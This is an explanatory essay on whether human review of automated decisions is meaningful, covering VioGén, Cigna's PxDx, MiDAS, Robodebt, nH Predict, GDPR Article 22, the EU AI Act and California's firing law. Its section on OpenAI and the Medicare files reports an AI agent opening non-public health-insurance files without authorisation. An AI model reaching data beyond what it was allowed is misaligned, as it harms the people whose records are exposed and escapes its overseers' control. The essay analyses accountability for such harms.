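Spanish police use a similar system, VioGén, to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner. An officer enters a woman's answers to a set of questions, and the software rates her risk of further abuse from none to extreme. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) quotes officials as saying that the police accept about 95% of the ratings, although they are trained to overrule a rating when the evidence calls for it. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The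 case of Viogén* gives the same figure. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces it to a 2014 study, so all three reports may rely on the same measurement, which is more than ten years old.

The New York Times also found that, in a judicial review of 98 killings, VioGén had rated 55 of the women as being at negligible or low risk. We can't tell from this how often officers should have overruled the software without knowing how many women received the same ratings and came to no harm, and what each officer could have learned at the time. Spain's Interior Ministry says that about 8% of the women with a negligible rating reported being harmed again, so an officer who accepted that rating would usually have been right that the woman would not report more violence. The people who designed the scale decided whether that risk was low enough to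 call negligible before any officer saw a case.

The ministry had the records to find out more. Eticas (2024), an organisation that audits algorithms, offered to examine the system from the inside for free. Officials welcomed the offer but never accepted it, so Eticas studied VioGén from outside, partly by working with women who had received its ratings. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). *El Estado algorítmico* goes further than these records allow when it argues from VioGén and RisCanvi that the human oversight required by European law is ineffective in practice. That may be true, but a 95% acceptance rate can't establish it without some evidence about the cases officers accepted.

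### What an override rate leaves out

For example, suppose officers at the benefits agency override 48 of the model's 4,800 monthly suspension recommendations, or 1%. The table describes three agencies with this same override rate.

| The model | The officers | Overrides | Wrong suspensions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in 1% of cases | Find every mistake and reject nothing else | 48 | 0 |
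| Wrong in 5% of cases | Find a fifth of the mistakes and reject nothing else | 48 | 192 |
| Wrong in 5% of cases | Reject one file in a hundred at random | 48 | About 238 |

In general, if the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and officers reject a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its right ones, then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

An agency that knows only the override rate has one equation with three unknowns. A higher rate would not show whether officers catch mistakes either, because officers who reject 5% of files at random produce the same rate as officers who find all 240 mistakes.

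To do better, the agency has to check some of the suspensions its officers approved. If it investigated 200 of them properly, it would expect to find no mistakes in the top row, about eight in the middle row and about ten in the bottom row. That is enough to tell a good model from a bad one, but not to tell weak officers from officers who are guessing. To distinguish those, it should investigate the 48 overrides. All of them would be correct in the middle row, but only two or three in the bottom row.

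Agencies often rely on appeals instead, because collecting them costs nothing extra. But the people who appeal are not a random sample. Someone who is ill or does not understand the letter may accept a wrong decision, while someone with a strong case and a helpful relative is more likely to challenge it. An agency with few appeals may have made few mistakes, or it may have made complaining difficult.

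Poland's program also had no agreed standard for judging whether a profile was wrong, so checking a sample of accepted profiles would not show how many were. A clerk could see only that a particular profile was absurd. Profiles were legally supposed to suit people's needs, but nobody measured those needs. The ministry instead tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the second profile and split the rest equally between the other two.

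### Approving in seconds

How long a reviewer spends on a case is sometimes more informative than how often she overrides the recommendation. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of the news organisation ProPublica described PxDx, a program at the US health insurer Cigna. PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would cover for the patient's diagnosis. When a claim did not match the list, a company doctor signed the refusal, often as part of a batch.

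Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The officer in version B has about two minutes per file, which is still too little time to read it.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not artificial intelligence, and that it did not stop anyone from getting treatment because it was used after doctors had provided the care. Many of the refusals may also have been correct. If a plan does not cover a test for a certain diagnosis, checking a list can establish that as well as a doctor's review can. The review times are therefore little guide to the error rate, but they do show that the doctors did not examine patients' files, because nobody can read one in 1.2 seconds. A signature on a refusal was therefore no evidence that a doctor had judged the case, and Cigna could not reasonably treat it as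 a check on the list.

Long review times would prove less than short ones, because an officer can leave a file open for half an hour while she does something else. Review time is useful mainly for setting a minimum, below which the agency cannot claim that a review took place.

AI developers have begun to publish similar records for agents. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software, asks the user's permission by default before taking certain actions. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and gave this as a reason for letting another model screen the actions instead of asking the user each time.

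Another of its reports, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for several hundred sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and begun watching for trouble, which in Baum and Laux's terms is a move from being in the loop to being on it. That could be better oversight than approving every step, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, on which the agent goes wrong more often. Again, we would need to know which harmful actions they failed to stop. These figures also come from a company that sells the agent, and most of its users are checking work they asked for themselves. They often suffer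 the consequences of a wrong approval, whereas an officer who approves a wrong suspension does not lose her own income.

### Screeners who rejected wrong scores

Reviewers in real offices sometimes notice when a program is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) describes an example from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare hotline staff decide which reports the county should investigate. A model uses county records to give them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the child. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong information into the model, so some of the scores staff saw were incorrect.

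The researchers could calculate the correct scores afterwards, so they could compare how screeners responded to right and wrong ones. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated. An override rate alone could not have shown this, because the researchers also needed to know which scores were wrong. They had that information by chance, as a result of the fault.

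The screeners had several advantages over the officer in version B. They had spoken to the person making the report, and they could look at the family's records. If the fault left out part of a family's history, the score might look too low to a screener who had just read that history. Deciding whether to investigate a report had also been their job before the county bought the model, so they had some idea of what a reasonable score would be.

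The screeners' success may not carry over to the mistakes that worry the benefits agency most. A data fault makes the score disagree with the file, but a pattern the model learned from past cases, such as the link between irregular income and fraud, makes the score agree with something in the file and perhaps with the officer's own suspicions. She may need to be told that the pattern is unreliable before she will question it. Still, the study is a good reason not to conclude from Poland or PxDx that human review is bound to be a formality. The screeners had their own information and could act on it, while many officials in the other cases lacked either the information or the ability to act.

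### Fraud findings in Michigan

Courts and official inquiries can establish who removed a check and what that person knew, which cannot be learned from an override rate. However, they usually examine a system because it has gone badly wrong, and they are unlikely to examine an agency whose officers catch most of its mistakes. Their findings are therefore a poor guide to how often review fails.

In October 2013 the US state of Michigan began using a program called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. When an employer's records seemed to conflict with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, or the answers met certain conditions, the program could find the claimant guilty of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the sum from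 wages and tax refunds. Some people never saw the questionnaire because the agency had sent it to an online account they no longer used.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015. Robert Charette reports the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

| How the agency reached the finding | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings, roughly |
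|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| MiDAS with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Cases with some human involvement had an error rate about half that of cases without it. At the higher rate, the cases with human involvement would have included about 19,200 wrong findings instead of 9,900. The difference of 9,300 may not be due to the staff, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Claimants who answered the questionnaire may have been more likely to reach a member of staff, and their answers may have contained the facts that cleared them. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a brief look at one document.

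The comparison is more useful for judging the state's defence. Even if people prevented all 9,300 errors, 44% of the findings they took part in were wrong, so their involvement would have given a claimant accused of fraud almost no reassurance. The state also could not defend the automatic findings by saying that its staff would have done no better, because the only evidence it had suggested that they would have done better.

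In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court allowed people who had lost money to seek damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional right to due process. They did not have to identify the official who should have reviewed their files. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme removed a similar check, and a public inquiry later traced the decision to particular people. The government used the scheme to look for welfare recipients who had been overpaid because they earned more than they reported. Before it began, government staff compared tax records with the income recipients had declared, picked out the cases that looked most serious, and could ask employers for payslips before deciding whether there was a debt. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, fully running by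 2016, the government could send about that many notices in a week.

The system made the recipient do the checking. She received a letter saying that her records did not match and asking her to explain. If she could not produce old payslips, or did not reply, the system took her yearly income figure from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result. In most cases, no staff member examined the recipient's circumstances first.

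Suppose that a seasonal worker earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$26,000 for the year, and honestly claims benefits for the other 13, when she earns nothing. Averaged over all 26 fortnights, her income is A$1,000 a fortnight, which makes it look as though she hid earnings while on benefits. MiDAS made the same mistake by spreading earnings over a quarter. A person who looked at the payslips would have seen the mistake at once.

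A Federal Court judge found in 2021 that the government had raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. Its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow the scheme's income averaging. She found that Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the scheme was proposed and later prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal objection had disappeared from the papers. Morrison rejected the findings about him. Holmes also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department that ran the scheme, took no substantive action when she learned of information that pointed to its illegality.

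Holmes named some people in a sealed chapter and referred them to other bodies. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the service's code of conduct. The National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate the people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025. Recipients got A$112 million in compensation under a settlement approved in 2021, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

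Learning from past cases does not seem to be what causes the trouble over responsibility, because Robodebt had the same trouble without it. Its central rule was division by 26, which any official could have worked through on paper. Yet it took about seven years, a court case and a royal commission to establish who was responsible. Officials were able to pass over the legal advice, and recipients struggled to get an explanation, even though no opaque model was involved.

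Most of what the commission investigated lay outside the formula: who proposed to act on averages, who had seen the legal advice, and who decided that staff need not check a debt before the letter went out. The answers would have been the same if a neural network had produced the debts. Matthias could reply that the commission found people to blame because the rule was readable and its fault was in the design, whereas with a learned model, officials might honestly say that nobody knew it treated seasonal workers unfairly. This is a fair point about the pattern inside the model, but it doesn't apply to the decisions made outside it.

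The commission's findings also depended on its terms of reference. The government had asked it to find out who was responsible for designing and establishing the scheme, so it is not surprising that the commission named ministers and senior officials. It could not convict anybody, and it was not asked whether a better-run system of automatic debts would have been acceptable. The findings are strong evidence that Robodebt left no gap in culpability, but weaker evidence about schemes in which officials sought advice, followed it and still caused harm.

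### nH Predict

In the dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict, a court has yet to establish most of the kinds of facts that the Robodebt commission could rely on. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with past patients. In November 2023, families of people in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans sued the company in Minnesota. These plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance for older people. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates in place of doctors' judgement and cut off payment for care that patients still needed.

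The complaint's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but this figure is the share of appealed refusals that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At that rate, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The reversals are a good reason to investigate the other 9,980 refusals, which might have been mostly right or mostly wrong, but they don't establish the model's error rate.

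UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need and that its staff decide according to the plan and Medicare's rules. If so, the family of someone who lost care should be able to find out who made the decision and what that person considered. If staff simply adopted the predicted date, they were in the same position as the officer in version B.

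In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed to the exchange of evidence, because the plan's documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. He did not find that the model had replaced doctors or that any refusal was wrong.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a US Senate subcommittee report, found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for requests for post-hospital care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. The increase fits the families' account, but the rate could also have risen because the company changed its criteria or received different requests. The most helpful records would be those a judge can order a company to produce, showing how often staff departed from the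 predicted date, how long they spent on each case, and what happened to those who departed from it often.

### OpenAI and the Medicare files

All these organisations had at least arranged for the computer to make a recommendation about the person concerned. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, appeared at an Australian parliamentary hearing over an AI agent that had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had reviewed the action beforehand, so the company could not point to an officer who had approved it.

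OpenAI still had to answer for what the agent did. Members of parliament can ask what the agent was allowed to do, what should have stopped it, who was monitoring it and how soon anyone noticed. These questions are fair, on Baum and colleagues' account, even if no one at OpenAI foresaw this action. In their terms, it was a specification failure if OpenAI had never ruled out this kind of access, and a compliance failure if OpenAI had ruled it out and the agent went ahead anyway.

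A parliamentary committee can question a company in public, but it cannot decide a claim for damages. The explanation given at a hearing may be unsatisfactory, and appearing there does not establish that anyone deserves blame. The people whose files the agent opened may want to know what it read and whether it kept a copy. The answers depend on the records OpenAI and Medicare kept at the time.

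## How legislators and courts assign responsibility

A parliamentary committee can demand an explanation, but it cannot order anyone to repay Ana. She needs a law that applies to her suspension and a court or tribunal to enforce it to get the money back. Laws on automated decisions are societies' latest answers to the old question of who is responsible for harm that nobody intended.

Legal liability and blame can fall on different people. A careful employer may still have to pay under vicarious liability, and a careless manager may owe nothing if no law covers the loss. Legislators also consider factors unrelated to blame, such as the cost of compliance. In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on automated firing decisions. He agreed that unregulated systems can harm workers (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*), but thought the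 bill put too many duties on businesses with harmless software.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if a contract with the person makes the automated decision necessary, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads the article as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they have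 never heard of it.

European data protection regulators advised, in guidance they adopted in 2018, that an organisation cannot avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to click "approve". They said that oversight must be more than a token gesture, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The CJEU addressed another way to avoid responsibility, in which one company produces a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a loan to a person identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA for an explanation. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, but kept its weightings secret and argued that lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to pursue the matter, and OQ sued.

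The dispute in the SCHUFA case was about whether a score could be a decision under Article 22. According to the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody contested that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough for the article to apply.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), in case C-634/21, held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's fear of "a lacuna in legal protection" if only the bank's refusal counted, because companies could then avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

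The lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, said it had decided nothing. The court closed this gap in accountability by treating the score itself as a decision, which let OQ question SCHUFA about it.

The ruling also makes a scoring company's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* notes that the CJEU left the German court to establish how much the score had mattered in OQ's case, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for it. If a developer sells the same model to two agencies, and one suspends every claimant who scores above 0.8 while the other only sends letters, the developer might therefore be making decisions about the first agency's claimants but not the second's. To know its legal position, it has to ask its customers what they do with the scores.

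A court can judge the score's influence better by asking whether officers would have decided differently without it than by counting whether they followed it in "almost all cases." Officers in version C who found all 240 of the month's mistakes would still approve 95% of the model's recommendations. The agency could test the score's influence by giving officers 100 flagged files with the scores removed. If they suspended 95 of them anyway, the score would affect little beyond which files they opened. If they suspended only 40, the score would be changing the outcome in many cases.

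In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU added to what organisations must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Under this ruling, the agency would have to tell Ana which facts about her raised her score, not just that she scored 0.93.

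Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed rewriting it in November 2025 as part of a wider simplification of EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft by the member states appears to have dropped the rewrite, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states announced their agreed position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks with the European Parliament would start only once Parliament had agreed its position. Until the two sides agree on a new text, the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling apply.

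### How much involvement is enough

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The replacement, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect in February 2026. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. A minister can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful.

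British law explicitly tests whether the human reviewer did anything useful, but less depends on the result than in the EU. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions as long as it tells the person affected and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, which many benefit files contain. The Act does not require payments to continue during a review, so Ana could go six weeks without money before she received the human intervention she was entitled to.

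The rules that California's privacy regulator sets for businesses contain a more precise test. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses that output and any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. These conditions correspond closely to the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. The officer in version B might meet the first and third conditions, but she cannot do the required analysis in two minutes.

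None of these tests requires the reviewer to be good at finding mistakes. An officer who reads every file for thirty minutes and still misses three-quarters of the wrong recommendations, as many people in the experiments did, counts as meaningfully involved. The decision is then legally hers and her employer's, which fairly describes who made it but gives Ana little reason to trust it.

### Providers, deployers and reviewers under the EU AI Act

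The EU AI Act places duties on organisations before anything goes wrong. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. The agency's model would be one of them. The Act also covers providers (developers that put a system on the market) based outside the EU, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), confirms.

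Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to follow it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This last requirement offers limited protection, because the students in Skitka's experiment knew that their computer aid made mistakes and still followed most of its wrong recommendations.

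Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. The article does not mention time, but it would be hard to argue that an officer with two minutes for each file has the necessary support.

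The two articles place no duties on the reviewer. If oversight fails because nobody trained her, the deployer has broken the law. Legislators have thus avoided one way of making reviewers into moral crumple zones, although her employer can still discipline her under its own rules. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. Each member state decides how far it may fine its own public authorities, so the agency may face no fine.

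Baum and colleagues argue that rules set in advance, and inspected and revised afterwards, can count as human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns whether people can control the system. If they are right, a well-run version A could satisfy the AI Act and still breach the GDPR. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns whether a person had a part in the individual decision, and nobody would take part in the decision about Ana.

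The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because, according to its preamble, late technical standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Systems for uses such as employment and credit assessment were due to comply from 2 August 2026, as National Law Review (2026) reports. The new date for those systems, and for the agency's, is 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that already have their own safety laws is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

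The Omnibus also changed two rules that affect reviewers and the people who manage them. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The second change, which is more helpful to Ana, allows deployers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for bias in their systems where strictly necessary. A manager who never compared error rates between ethnic groups will therefore find it harder to argue that privacy law prevented the comparison.

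### California's law on firing

On 30 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, a narrower version of a bill he had vetoed. Supporters call it the No Robo Bosses Act. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the law applies to private and public employers from 1 July 2027. It forbids them to use automated systems to break employment, safety or civil rights laws, to infer an employee's protected status, such as race or disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it. Its human review rules cover only decisions to discipline or fire an employee, not decisions to hire. California has also barred hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*.

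An employer must not rely *solely* on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies *primarily* on one, it must direct a human reviewer to corroborate the decision. If the reviewer cannot do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use the output for the decision. This gives the reviewer more power than many reviewers have, because a supervisor cannot lawfully overrule that conclusion and use the output anyway.

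The standard for corroboration is much weaker. The reviewer may consult personnel files, colleagues' reviews or interviews with witnesses, but the law also lets her use the same data that produced the output. Suppose a warehouse program recommends firing a worker because his scanner recorded few parcels. A manager could open the scanner's log, see the low count, and call the recommendation corroborated. She would have confirmed that the program read the log correctly, but not that the scanner was working.

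The employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name someone the worker can contact and, on request, give a meaningful description of the worker's data that the system used. The notice requirement makes a token review riskier for the employer, because the notice would then contain a false statement.

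Under California's No Robo Bosses Act, once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This is fair, since the employer holds the records. But National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out that the law never defines "primarily relies". The clause on proof also refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", while the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" is probably left over from earlier drafts, which covered it as well, but an employer could argue that the clause does not apply to firings.

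The penalty is $500 for each violation. If a proper review takes half an hour and costs $25, an employer saves money by skipping it unless it expects to be caught more than one time in twenty. One firing might involve several violations, and a court can add punitive damages and legal fees, so the real deterrent may be stronger. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors are responsible for enforcement. An earlier draft would have let workers sue for damages themselves, but the legislature removed that provision.

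### Who pays

Most people in Ana's position would start with an appeal. A benefits tribunal has to decide whether she was entitled to the money, and if she was, the agency must pay it. The tribunal does not have to find out who was careless or whether anyone reviewed her case. But back payment will not cover the cost of an eviction, so she would need to claim compensation for that.

Under the GDPR, a person can claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the regulation, including an unlawful automated decision. The CJEU has held that the organisation is presumed to be at fault unless it proves that it was not responsible in any way. In 2024 the court added that an organisation cannot avoid paying merely by showing that someone working under its authority made the mistake. An agency therefore could not pass Ana's claim on to the officer.

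The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. A court can presume a defect if the technical complexity of the case would make it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so Ana could not claim for her six weeks without money. She might have a claim if the suspension made her ill, but she would still have to persuade a court that a wrong fraud score makes a product unsafe.

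The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove that a careless user or developer of AI had caused a loss. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, leaving most claims of that kind to each country's own law.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law only partly rejects Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was at fault. Matthias's argument was mostly about foresight, so a developer could still use much of it in court.

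In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held an airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, the chatbot told him that he could book a flight at once and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which contradicted another page on the airline's website. Air Canada refused him a refund and suggested that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal rejected this argument because it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

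| Route to payment | Who may have to pay | Does anyone have to be at fault? | Would a human sign-off change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal against the suspension | The agency | No | No |
| Compensation under the GDPR for an unlawful automated decision | The agency, or a company whose score decides the case | Yes, but the law presumes it | Only if the review was meaningful, because Article 22 would then no longer apply |
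| Revised Product Liability Directive | Mainly the developer | No, but the product must be defective | No |
| Negligence claim in California, where AB 316 applies | The developer or the agency | Yes | Possibly, because a defendant may blame the person who signed |
| A claim like Moffatt's | The company that uses the system | Yes | Probably not, because a company also answers for its employees' careless statements |

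The laws in the third and fourth rows treat a careless reviewer very differently. Under the directive, a developer's liability to the victim is not reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If faulty software recommends a dangerous drug dose and a hurried doctor approves it, the developer still owes the patient full compensation. In California, the developer could cite the doctor's approval as evidence that she was partly at fault, and might pay less if the jury agreed. The European rule is better for the patient, whose compensation does not depend on how the developer and doctor divide the blame. It also gives developers less reason to insist that customers add a person who approves everything.

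None of this determines who deserves blame. A payment under the directive also doesn't replace the explanation that strict moral answerability requires. An insurer can make that payment, but it would be odd for it to apologise to Ana on the developer's behalf.

### Whether the law should require oversight at all

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that many of these laws do harm. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he examined 41 policies from several countries. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, for the reasons found in experiments on automation bias. He also argues that the policies legitimise faulty systems. Officials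 and the public worry less about an algorithm if a person makes the final decision, so a government can adopt one that nobody would accept on its own. When it causes harm, the vendor and the agency can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

The benefits agency's budget helps explain why this could happen. If a law required only that an officer approve each suspension, the agency could comply with version B, which takes 160 hours a month and costs £6,400 at £40 an hour. Version C costs £96,000. An officer in version B who properly reads sixteen random files a day would stop about sixteen of the month's 240 mistakes. The agency would have a legal defence, but about 224 people would still be left without their money.

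Green's first criticism is well supported, but it goes too far if it means that reviewers never help. Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County noticed when a fault had corrupted the scores. The evidence for his second is more mixed. UnitedHealth used the kind of defence he has in mind when it told the families suing over nH Predict that its staff make the decisions. But Robodebt and MiDAS did much of their damage after officials had taken people out of the process. Governments will evidently adopt a bad system without promising human review, even if that promise makes adoption easier.

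Legislatures also have reasons to keep the requirements even if reviewers catch few errors. A right to contest a decision is of little use if nobody at the agency has the authority to change it. A requirement to involve a person also obliges an organisation to name and train that person and record what they did, and a court can later order the organisation to produce those records. If a legislature simply repealed the requirement, some agencies would save £6,400 by moving from version B to version A and would not spend the money on a better model.

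Green would replace reliance on human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it. People could still take part in decisions under this proposal. The disagreement is over what an agency may claim because it has a reviewer, and Green is persuasive on this point. An agency that relies on review to make its system acceptable should have to show how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

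Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act set no minimum for this. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine want the Act to require tests of oversight, and the agency could run one for £2,000 by planting 100 invented files. A regulator could demand the result before accepting that oversight is effective. The test would not show whether the agency should use a fraud model at all, which Green wants the public to consider first.

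### The agency's three versions

Version A is unlawful in the EU unless one of the exceptions to Article 22 applies. Consent is a doubtful basis because a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse. The contract exception does not apply because a benefit is not a contract, so the agency would need a statute that authorises automatic suspensions and protects claimants. Germany's general law on administrative procedure permits a fully automated decision only if a statute provides for it and the official would have had no discretion. Deciding that a score of 0.93 justifies stopping someone's income involves judgement, so version A would probably fail a rule like that. In the United Kingdom, the agency could run version A with the safeguards described above, unless the model used sensitive data such as health records.

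The officer's approval in version B makes little legal difference. European regulators would probably call it a token gesture, and two minutes seems too short to count as meaningful involvement under the British test. The agency would have the same obligations as in version A. In practice it might be worse off, because an agency that believes a person has decided each case will not have set up the safeguards for automated decisions. If the developer ran the model and sent the agency only scores, the developer might be making the decisions under the SCHUFA ruling, since every score above 0.8 leads to a suspension.

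Version C should count as human decision-making under both laws, as long as officers actually use their time and their authority to refuse. Article 22 would then give Ana no special right to human intervention or to contest the result. If a careful officer suspended her payment by mistake, she would rely on an ordinary appeal, as she would if the agency had no model. In the EU, from December 2027, the developer would still have to design the model for effective oversight, and the agency would have to train and support its officers.

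California's firing law would not help Ana, because she is not the agency's employee, but it could help her officer. Suppose the agency used software to score officers by how many files they closed, and the software recommended firing an officer who spent forty minutes on difficult cases. The agency could not fire her on the score alone. If the score was its main reason, someone would have to corroborate it, and the agency would have to tell her so in writing. That might protect an officer who reviews files carefully, but only if whoever corroborated the score looked at something other than the number of files she had closed.

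A legislature could also make version A lawful by passing the statute that Article 22 requires. The model would still suspend 240 people a month who were entitled to their money. The manager would have followed the law and could truthfully tell Ana so, and Ana could also ask the legislators who voted for the statute to justify it. But the manager would still have chosen the threshold, and a statute that permitted automatic suspensions would not have forced her to ignore the error rate for seasonal workers.
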